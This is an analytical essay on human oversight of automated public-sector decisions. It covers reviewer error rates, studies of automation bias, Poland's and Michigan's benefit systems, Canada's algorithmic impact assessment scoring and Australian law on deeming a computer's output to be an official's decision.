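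The clerk who signs a batch of 50 claims in 15 minutes has 18 seconds for each, and in practice she opens a few and signs the rest unread. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a similar case study about recruitment, in which a tool grades job applicants red, amber or green, and a manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager's training said to review every score. Whether a decision is solely automated therefore has to be judged separately for each person. In the clerk's batch, the few claimants whose files she opened may have had a human decision, but the others did not.

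This seems too strict for the 50 students who lose the same allowance under the same change in the law, since the clerk would learn little from opening their files. It might not apply to them under the ICO's draft, because software that only applies a set rule may not be making a decision. But an agency can't tell from the rule alone that the files are alike, and the cleaner's claim, for example, would have looked like all the others in its batch.

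## How often human reviewers catch a system's errors

A case reviewer can correct a wrong proposal, but she can also replace a correct one with a mistake. Let e be the share of all claims on which the software proposes the wrong decision, d the share of those wrong proposals that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct proposals that they wrongly override. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

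The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they add.

Suppose the housing agency's software is wrong on 2% of claims, and its reviewers correct half of the wrong proposals but wrongly change 1% of the correct ones. Of 10 million claims, the software gets 200,000 wrong. The reviewers fix 100,000 of these but introduce 98,000 new errors among the 9.8 million claims the software got right. The error rate falls from 2% to 1.98%. Full review costs the agency about €94 million a year, or about €47,000 for each of the 2,000 fewer errors.

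### Why review adds less to an accurate system

Review lowers the error rate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which means ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. As e shrinks, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions they could wrongly override. In the table, d stays at 50% and f at 1%, and only the software's accuracy changes. The last column shows how many times more likely reviewers must be to override a wrong proposal than a correct one before review lowers the error rate.

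| Software's error rate, all claims | Error rate after review | Break-even ratio of d to f |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 4 |
| 5% | 3.45% | 19 |
| 2% | 1.98% | 49 |
| 1% | 1.49% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1.05% | 999 |

In practice, d and f probably change with the software too. A reviewer who finds one mistake in a thousand files has little reason to expect one in the next file, and the mistakes that remain in a good system are likely to be less obvious. But she may learn to leave correct proposals alone. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the research, reports that people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems become more advanced, and that humans and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone.

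Review can still be worth paying for. The formula weights all errors equally, but a tenant who is wrongly refused can lose her flat, while a wrong award costs the agency some money. If the 100,000 corrections are mostly wrong refusals and the 98,000 new errors are mostly small overpayments, the agency may reasonably accept the trade.

It can also assign reviewers to the claims where errors are common. Suppose the software flags 500,000 claims and is wrong on 20% of them. With the same d and f, reviewers fix 50,000 of the 100,000 errors and introduce 4,000 new ones. This takes 78 reviewers and costs about €100 per error removed. The saving depends on errors being more common among the flagged claims than among the rest.

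The formula also leaves out the later errors that an override prevents if it leads the agency to correct the rule.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green argues that in practice reviewers miss too many of a system's errors and wrongly override too many of its correct outputs. His survey includes 20 policies that restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 that stress that staff keep their discretion, and 7 that ask for human involvement to be "meaningful". The 14 include all ten documents he collected on American risk scores for criminal courts and child welfare. The documents' publishers point to the power to override as protection against a wrong score.

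Green then compares these hopes with research on how people use such tools. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Other studies found automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking, even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. These findings raise a problem for regulators, because *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), includes training and explainable outputs among the supports for good oversight.

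He concludes that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, so he thinks the policies do harm. He would instead require a two-stage approval process.

Green would first require the agency to justify the system in writing. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how well tests support the algorithm. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can decide mostly alone, and too much human involvement may make decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency adds the algorithm only if research shows that it helps. Green would also require an agency that wants human oversight to test it before launch, first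 with laypeople in a laboratory and then with its own staff, and to keep monitoring overrides afterward. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test before launch.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests "notice and comment", the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must respond to the public's comments.

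In The Parliament Magazine, researchers proposed that the EU AI Act require tests of human oversight. In their experiment, people did not learn to ignore the algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked.

Green's evidence is strongest for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody can check a forecast like this when the decision is made, so a judge who disagrees with the score is relying on another forecast. A benefits reviewer can often check the system's decision against a document such as a payslip. She could therefore catch a much larger share of errors (d) than a judge, if she has the time and knows what the law requires her to check.

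### Experiments with officials and professionals

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias and did not find it. They asked 605 Dutch citizens to act as members of a school board and choose which of three teachers to let go. Each teacher had a score from 1 to 10 and a short written evaluation from a personnel officer. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Half of the participants believed an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest believed human consultants had.

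Only 11.5% of the algorithm group dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9% of the consultant group. Most participants followed the written evaluation instead, although the instructions described the score as 95% accurate. If that figure had been real, many of these overrides would have been mistakes. The experiment measured whether people follow a score, but not whether they follow it when it is right.

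A second experiment, with 904 citizens, gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname in some versions. Participants were more willing to follow the score when it matched the stereotype, whether the score came from an algorithm or from people. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

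In all three experiments, reviewers saw the conflicting evidence on the same screen as the score. The results are therefore a poor guide to the cleaner's case, where the reviewer sees two figures that support the refusal and has to look for the payslip that contradicts it.

For the European Commission Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well at adding numbers or repaid more money. A third of the participants had no software, a third had a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third had a "fair" model that left both out. The instructions warned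 users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally often, but not very often. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they ignored it so often that they did no better than the group without software. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

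The generic model, which favoured men and Germans, still affected participants' choices. Without software, they slightly favoured women, but with this model they chose against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The reviewers therefore discarded much of the useful advice and adopted some of the discrimination, which means a high f and a low d in the formula. The centre's own account, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), argues for going beyond human checks on AI suggestions.

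A language model that drafts a refusal also writes reasons for it, and reviewers may find a fluent but wrong reason harder to resist than a wrong number. Both teams tested simple scores, so their experiments don't measure this difference.

### Poland's unemployment profiles

In 2014 Polish job centres began to use software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could apply for. About a third of them got the third profile, which in practice offered most of them nothing. The software took eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. The counsellor could then accept the profile or change it.

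Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites a 2015 ministry figure that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. It also reports that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so roughly half knew how to do it but very rarely did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a similar rate of just under 1 in 100.

The design of the job discouraged changes. Counsellors had to type a justification for each change, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every one. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes or less. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has focused on reviewers' mental limits and neglected conditions like these.

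The 0.58% figure nevertheless understates how much the counsellors influenced results. The people being profiled could not see the list of permitted answers, and the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem was having no address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The ministry's count did not include this kind of discretion, and counsellors who chose the answers had little need to override the result.

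The figure also doesn't show whether the counsellors were right to leave the other 99.42% of profiles alone, because nobody had an independent measure of which profiles were wrong. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. After the Constitutional Court ruled against its legal basis in 2018, the government decided to scrap the system.

### Michigan's fraud findings

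Michigan is a rarer case in which an agency later rechecked a large set of decisions, some made by software alone and some with a human involved. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that those who sued reached a $20 million settlement.

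The agency published its final review in August 2017, as *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covered 62,784 cases in which someone had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

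Many accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93%, a figure from a partial review in December 2016 (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). That review covered 22,427 findings made by software alone, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The later figure of 85% is better for fully automated findings. The agency overturned 43,928 findings, or about 70%, when findings that were not fully automated are also counted, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

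The error rate was about half as high in the cases that investigators handled, but they may have stopped more than half of the wrong accusations. The review included only cases that ended in a penalty, so the table omits any accusation that an investigator dropped. Suppose that 85 of every 100 referred accusations were wrong, as in the automated group, and that investigators confirmed all 15 sound ones. If 44% of the confirmed findings were wrong, about 12 wrong accusations got through and the investigators stopped about 73. But the agency did not refer cases at random. If it referred those with stronger evidence, the investigators may have stopped very few.

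The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) broke down the first 14,454 rechecked cases in which staff had taken part. The agency had reversed 47.5% of them, and 72% of those reversals came from its practice of taking the quarterly wages employers reported and spreading them evenly over every week of the quarter. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March therefore appeared to have worked in March and hidden it. The error in the cleaner's claim was similar. Without this practice, the reversal rate would have been about 13%.

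The investigators' agency used this practice to establish fraud until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so the investigators had not overlooked it. A reviewer who carefully applies the agency's method will confirm the errors that method produces, no matter how much time she has.

A reversal in Michigan does not prove that the claimant was entitled to the money. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which was reviewing its own conduct, says that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In the averaging cases, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do.

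### What reviewers can add

New information explained 15% of the reversals in the May 2017 figures. Staff reached the claimant and learned something that was not in the file. Software that works only from records would miss this information, as would a reviewer who only looks at a screen, but a reviewer who phones the claimant can get it.

The best-known success is in child welfare. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Green, citing *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges that they overrode many of the score's errors. A person screening a call knows what the caller alleged, which a score based on past records may not include. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite earlier findings that time pressure can increase over-reliance on software and that having to answer to others reduces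 it. These findings support a limit on caseloads and suggest that the Polish counsellors worked under close to the worst conditions. The counsellors did have to answer to supervisors, but mainly for disagreeing with the software.

Green also cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who received advice on every case responded weakly to it and often failed to notice when it was useful. People responded more when the software gave advice only in selected cases, after they had made an initial prediction. An agency could have reviewers decide a claim first and alert them only if the software's result differs sharply from theirs, though this would lose most of the time that automation saves.

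Software can also help people check cases. *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Michigan Advance, 2026) reports that Michigan's health department now uses an AI tool to help staff read food benefit cases line by line before the department pays. The state has a financial interest in avoiding errors because a new federal law ties its share of the cost to its payment error rate.

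### Telling a good system from an inattentive reviewer

The override rate equals ed + (1 − e)f, where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct decisions that they change. If Poland's counsellors never changed a correct decision, their 0.58% override rate could mean that the software was wrong 0.58% of the time and they caught every error, or that it was wrong 20% of the time and they caught about 3% of its errors. Setting a target for overrides would not help, since reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions.

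Rechecking a random sample can separate the two if experienced staff decide the claims again without seeing the software's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. If the software is wrong on 2% of claims, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 wrong proposals, enough to estimate d to within about 10 percentage points. At an hour per claim, this would take three reviewers about a year. If the software is wrong on very few claims, the low override rate was reasonable.

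Error seeding, which means adding files with known mistakes to reviewers' queues, measures d more cheaply and can measure it separately for each kind of mistake. It also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert. To test whether lack of time is the obstacle, the agency can give a randomly chosen group of reviewers half the usual queue and see whether they catch a larger share of the seeded errors. If they don't, the cause may be missing documents, fear of supervisors or an interface that makes overriding hard. If reviewers have information that the software lacks, their overrides should cite it, and the blind recheck should usually confirm those overrides.

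Pilot results may not hold once a system is fully deployed. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who relies more on an algorithm when it advises on a larger share of cases. If reviewers behave this way, a trial in which half of the claims come with a proposal will overstate how often reviewers disagree with the proposals when every claim has one.

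Rechecking also misses errors that come from the instructions. If Michigan had asked a second team of investigators in 2014 to redo the fraud cases with the same instructions, the team would have averaged the same wages and agreed with the first. Seeded errors would not have exposed the problem either, because the people who planted them would have thought averaging was correct. Someone has to compare the instructions with the law to find this kind of error.

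## Canada's impact levels and who must approve a system

A legal check before launch might have caught Michigan's wage averaging, and Canada's federal government requires one. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must consult its lawyers at the concept stage of a system and score the system's risks with a questionnaire. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels, from I (little to no impact) to IV (very high impact). The level determines who must approve the system and whether a human must make each final decision.

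The directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and became compulsory for new systems a year later. The government has amended it several times, most recently on 24 June 2025.

### Systems the directive leaves out

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's guide to its scope. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. National security systems are also exempt, although the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they can. The directive originally applied only to services for people outside government, but it now also protects federal employees.

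Older systems are exempt unless a department has significantly modified them since April 2020. Extending a system to a new group of clients counts as a significant modification, but routine maintenance does not. Canada's electronic travel authorisation system is exempt. Its software gives final approval to some applications, but *Uses of technology across the department*, a Government of Canada list of immigration tools, gives no impact assessment for it because the system is older than the requirement.

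The exclusion for calculations could matter even more. If the housing agency were Canadian and applied the exclusion to its division by 52, that step would need no assessment, peer review or approval. A department can also ask a government review board for an exception to a particular requirement.

### The questionnaire and its scoring

The directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program responsible for most of its requirements. This is a senior civil servant below the department's head, and the head may name someone else. The responsible official's first task is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system it built.

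Departments carry out their own assessments. Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that they do not have to work with the Treasury Board team that maintains the questionnaire. Benoit Deshaies, who helped run that team, told Kaye that assessments tend to be more robust when departments work with it. IT departments often handled the early assessments, sometimes without involving anyone who knew the relevant law.

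As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives these maximum scores:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
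| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The points for the risk questions add up to the raw impact score. The department deducts 15% from this score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77). The result, as a percentage, determines the impact level.

The table below combines the percentage bands with the approval rules in the directive's 2023 text and in a November 2024 draft. The rule on final decisions is the same in both texts and in the version now in force.

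| Impact level | Score | Who approves operation, 2023 text | Who approves operation, 2024 draft | Must a human make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Nobody | Assistant deputy minister | No |
| II | 26–50% | Nobody | Assistant deputy minister | No |
| III | 51–75% | Deputy head | Deputy head | Yes |
| IV | 76–100% | Treasury Board | Treasury Board | Yes |

The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant. High-impact systems (Levels III and IV) require approval of both the system and its individual decisions, so a department cannot avoid approving individual decisions by having someone more senior approve the system.

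### How a deduction can remove the human

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III. If the department also scores 62 on mitigation, the 15% deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The department then no longer needs a human to make each final decision and, under the 2023 text, no longer needs the deputy head's approval.

The Secretariat does not state outright what the percentage is a share of, but dividing by the maximum raw score fits the published results. An immigration assessment by IRCC (2023), the federal immigration department, gives a score of 52 and Level II. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps with employment insurance recalculations gives a score of 30 and Level I. If the scores were percentages, each system would be one level higher. This check is not conclusive,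 because the government has revised the questionnaire over the years and the maximum may have changed.

On the current scale, the deduction moves a system from Level III to Level II if its raw score is between about 86 and 99, and from Level IV to Level III if its raw score is between about 129 and 149. In the second case, the deputy head can approve the system instead of a committee of ministers.

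The deduction can save a busy agency a lot of money. If the housing agency were subject to the directive and its system scored 90, the deduction would mean it did not have to spend about €94 million a year on reviewers.

The mitigation questions cover consultations, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, including audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. These safeguards are useful, but a department could have most of them and still average the cleaner's wages over the year. A privacy assessment is a poor substitute for a person who might check her payslips. The deduction does give departments a reason to build in safeguards early, and the threshold is fairly demanding. Neither the immigration assessment, with 35 mitigation points, nor the employment insurance assessment, with 29, received a deduction.

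The weights can also produce odd results. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, but no other points, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be at Level II. A system with the maximum in the other four areas, but no points in those two, would have 109 points, or 64%, and be at Level III. Real systems are unlikely to be this lopsided, but the "impact level" still measures much more than the impact on people, and sensitive data can count for slightly more than serious consequences.

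### Unknown answers

The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it is not cautious for risk questions, because not knowing about a risk lowers the score.

If the team with the raw score of 90 could not answer risk questions worth six points, it would report 84, which is just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II even without a deduction for mitigation. A more cautious rule would assign the highest score to an unanswered risk question, which would give departments a reason to find the answer. But early assessments, which departments complete before they have designed much of the system, would then overstate the level. The Secretariat could avoid this by applying the rule only to the second assessment,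 just before launch.

### Peer review

Peer review is the main outside check on the score, and the directive requires it from Level II upwards. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV, who write separate reports. Reviewers can come from a university, a non-governmental organisation, a contractor or another part of government. For example, data scientists at the foreign ministry reviewed a model that IRCC built to assess eligibility for some youth work permits, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*.

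The reviewer first checks the questionnaire answers against the available evidence and confirms the impact level. If the answers are wrong enough to require a new assessment, the reviewer should pause the review until the department has addressed the errors. The rest of the review covers the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security and whether the system is ready to operate. Reviewers do not have to reproduce the system's results. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

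A careful peer reviewer could catch the six missing points in the example above. But a department that mistakenly rates a Level II system as Level I does not need a peer review, so nobody has to check the rating.

The reviewer advises the department but does not approve the system. The department chooses the reviewer, may pay for the work, and can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The reviewer's report and the department's response then go to the assistant deputy minister, who considers them before launch. The guide recommends choosing experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems.

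### Approval under the 2025 text

For Levels I and II, the 2023 text required the assistant deputy minister to complete and publish the assessment, but not to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The November draft of the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to close this gap. The assistant deputy minister would approve the operation of Level I and II systems and sign a summary of how each system is fair, effective and transparent and meets the directive's requirements. The department would send this summary to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the summary was meant to "increase and verify" compliance.

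The amended directive of June 2025 adopted at least part of this. *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026), a legal commentary that cites the new text clause by clause, reports that at every impact level a department must now approve the results of its assessment, as well as complete the assessment and publish the results. It also lists approval to operate among the requirements in the appendix that sets duties by level.

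It is less certain that the government adopted the draft's approval to operate for Levels I and II. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says only that the amendments "strengthen senior-level accountability". Several clauses also have different numbers in the final text than in the draft.

An official who approves an assessment accepts that its answers and score are correct, whereas an official who approves a system's operation accepts its remaining risks and allows it to affect people. An assistant deputy minister could truthfully approve an assessment of a dangerous system if the assessment described the danger accurately.

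At Levels I and II, the draft called for staff to check the system's quality and be able to override its decisions. At Levels III and IV, they would review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". Departments would also have to record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems, which could alert them to a mistake like the averaging. Reviewers could still miss such errors, and Mabkhout objects that the directive does not address automation bias even where it requires a human to decide.

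Systems that already existed had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the amended directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

### How many assessments departments publish

Departments must publish the final assessment on the Open Government Portal before launch, along with the peer review or a plain-language summary of it. Kaye counted 22 published assessments in August 2024, almost half of them from IRCC. By April 2026 there were 32, according to Mabkhout.

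That looks very low beside the federal AI Register, a public list of government AI systems that first appeared in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 systems on the register, from 42 institutions. Mabkhout sees the contrast as a sign that the directive's effects remain limited, but acknowledges that the directive does not cover every system on the register.

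The true gap is probably much smaller than the figure of 32 out of 409 suggests. Only 39% of the registered systems, or about 160, were in production, and departments don't need a final assessment until just before a system enters production. Das and colleagues also found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and many of these do tasks such as transcribing meetings. But an internal tool that summarises an applicant's file for an officer still falls under the directive, even if the applicant never sees the tool. To work out how many assessments are missing, someone would have to check each system against the rules on scope.

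The register would not help much with that check. Das and colleagues argue that it presents AI systems as reliable tools and leaves out how staff use their judgement, what training they receive and how uncertain the outputs are. They call the result "visibility without contestability". The fields they list include each system's purpose, developer and data sources, but not its impact level or the official who approved it, so a claimant would have to look elsewhere to find out whom to question.

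### Levels in practice

In 2023, a member of Parliament asked departments for their assessments and for any findings that they had broken the directive. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a published copy of the immigration department's answer, lists seven assessments, all at Level II. They covered quite different systems, including tools for visitor visas, refugee sponsorship, work permits and fraud detection, and four of the seven systems used AI.

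Since all seven were at Level II, the directive did not require a human to make the final decision in any of them. In most of IRCC's automated streams, software approves an applicant's eligibility in routine cases, but an officer still checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. In the emergency travel program for Ukrainians, however, software gave some applications final approval. The 2023 text did not require approval of that system or human sign-off on its individual decisions.

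Neither the answer to Parliament nor Mabkhout's commentary mentions a Level IV system. If none exists, the Treasury Board has not yet used its power to approve one. The reason might be that departments avoid automating the most serious decisions, or that the questionnaire rarely gives a score above 75%. A department with strong safeguards would need a raw score of about 150 out of 169 to reach Level IV.

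### Visitor visas

IRCC's system for visitor visa applications from abroad is the best-documented example. It sorts applications by complexity and approves eligibility in some routine cases. Only officers can refuse an application, and they can reopen an automated finding of eligibility if they find something that affects it.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the official assessment of this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. According to the assessment, officers do not know the software's rules or see its analysis. This protects them from automation bias, since they have no score to follow. But it also means that an officer cannot check why the software found someone eligible, and has to assess eligibility again from the file.

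The assessment rates the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software makes only positive decisions. Das and colleagues object that this overlooks the harm of waiting. One applicant wanted her parents to visit before her baby was due in November and feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Others compared waiting times to guess when they might hear back, while the official estimate rose from about 210 days to more than 390.

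These accounts show that visa decisions have serious effects, but not how much of the harm comes from the software. Posts about visitor visas made up only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 collected, and people who are refused or kept waiting are more likely to post. Officers made the refusals, and the delays might have been longer without automation. The criticism is stronger when applied to the questionnaire. Applications that the software does not approve go to an officer's queue, so software that only approves applications can still affect how long everyone else waits.

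The system's peer review also shows a weakness in the rules. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model in 2018, before the directive existed. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page for the system, the review does not cover everything the directive does. It was still useful on technical matters. The reviewers praised the decision tree model for being transparent but suggested trying more complex methods. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

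### Sanctions

IRCC told Parliament that nobody had found the department or any of its employees in breach of the directive, and that it had received a perfect score on the subject in a government management review. The score is some evidence that IRCC followed the procedure, but it does not show that the department's questionnaire answers were right or that its systems made good decisions.

The 2023 text let the Treasury Board respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, and referred to a separate framework of consequences for institutions and individuals. The November 2024 draft deleted this section. The final text seems to omit it too, because the section that came after it is now number 8, as in the draft. That section was number 9 in 2023, counting on from the section on the Secretariat's duties.

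The Treasury Board would still have considerable power without that section, because departments depend on it for funding. Mabkhout notes that it could withhold money from a department that ignores a directive. That would be a drastic response to a missing questionnaire, and it could harm the people who rely on the department's services. Mabkhout adds that the assistant deputy minister is probably the only individual who could face consequences, and only if someone in government decides to impose them.

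The directive binds departments as an internal instruction but gives outsiders no rights, so a refused applicant cannot sue simply because a department skipped the peer review. She can still challenge her refusal under ordinary administrative law, for example by arguing that the official followed a policy so rigidly that he never considered her case.

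## Attaching an automated decision to a named official

A claimant can argue that an official applied a policy too rigidly only if an official considered the claim. If software refuses the claim and nobody signs off the refusal, no official has considered it. Legislators wrote most administrative law for human decision-makers, so when a decision is fully automated, many of the rules on conflicts of interest, advice to applicants, discretion and misconduct in office apply to nobody.

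Australian statutes treat the software's output as the decision of a minister or department head. Finland's government tried to make the head of one agency liable for every automated decision, but a parliamentary committee rejected the idea. Finnish officials must now approve a formal deployment decision before automated decision-making begins.

### The letter in *Pintarich*

In November 2014, the Australian taxpayer Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) to waive the interest. An ATO officer, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with Pintarich and his accountant and typed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter, in a deputy commissioner's name, said the ATO would accept a payment of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this sum included interest.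 Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time.

The sum was about A$318,000 less than Pintarich owed. Celantano had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the ATO considered the interest. He had not decided whether to waive the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. In May 2016 the ATO agreed to waive only part of it. Pintarich argued that the ATO had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter.

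Pintarich lost two to one in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision requires both a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and no officer had reached a conclusion about the interest. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

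Justice Kerr, dissenting, compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. Kerr thought such an official has still made a decision. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. He also pointed out that the majority's test came from a refugee case on a different question, whether a tribunal had already made its decision when late submissions arrived.

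In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, and calls the refusal a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision.

In *Pintarich*, an officer with the power to decide chose the template and filled it in, so the case did not involve full automation. The majority accepted that their test might not suit every legal question. But if a court applied the test to software acting alone, the output would never be a decision unless a statute made it one. The housing agency could then take back an award it had sent by mistake, and the cleaner might be unable to challenge her refusal in court. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision" in Australia's main judicial review statute.

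### Deeming the output to be an official's decision

A deeming provision treats something as true for legal purposes, whether or not it is. Under the usual Australian formula, according to OPC, a decision made by the operation of the system "is taken to be made by" a nominated person. That person is typically the minister, the secretary (the civil servant who heads a department) or an agency's chief executive. The provision supplies the decision-maker that was missing in *Pintarich*, without requiring proof of what was in that person's mind.

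Such laws are common. Huggins cites a 2017 news report that found 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies that let computers make decisions on behalf of the responsible officer. Services Australia, which pays most federal benefits, lists one such provision in its guide to social security law under the heading "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions".

The person who holds the power may not control the software. The *National Health Act 1953* lets the minister arrange for computer programs to take administrative action that is legally the minister's, but puts the programs under the secretary's control. In some schemes, no individual holds the power. A provision is meant to nominate a natural person, but OPC's list of usual nominees includes the agency itself where the agency is a separate legal entity. Section 66 of the *Business Names Registration Act 2011*,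 Kerr's example in *Pintarich*, treats the computer's decision as the decision of an agency.

Deeming would help the cleaner with her appeal. The refusal would count as a decision, she would know whose it was, and a tribunal could review it if the statute allowed appeals. Deeming would help her much less if she wanted an explanation, because the secretary would be the legal author of 2 million refusals a year without having read any of them. The usual formula does not require the secretary to approve or understand the system either. Under the *Carltona* doctrine, by contrast, some official has considered each decision made in the minister's name.

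If an officer replaces the computer's decision with another, the statute should also make clear whether the claimant can appeal against the new decision. OPC tells agencies to settle this when they plan the legislation. It also warns them that Senate committees will look for provisions that let software make discretionary or evaluative decisions.

### Australia's unfinished reform

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government. The government agreed to consider a consistent legal framework after a royal commission reported in July 2023 on Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt recovery scheme, as Brookes reports in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General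 to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

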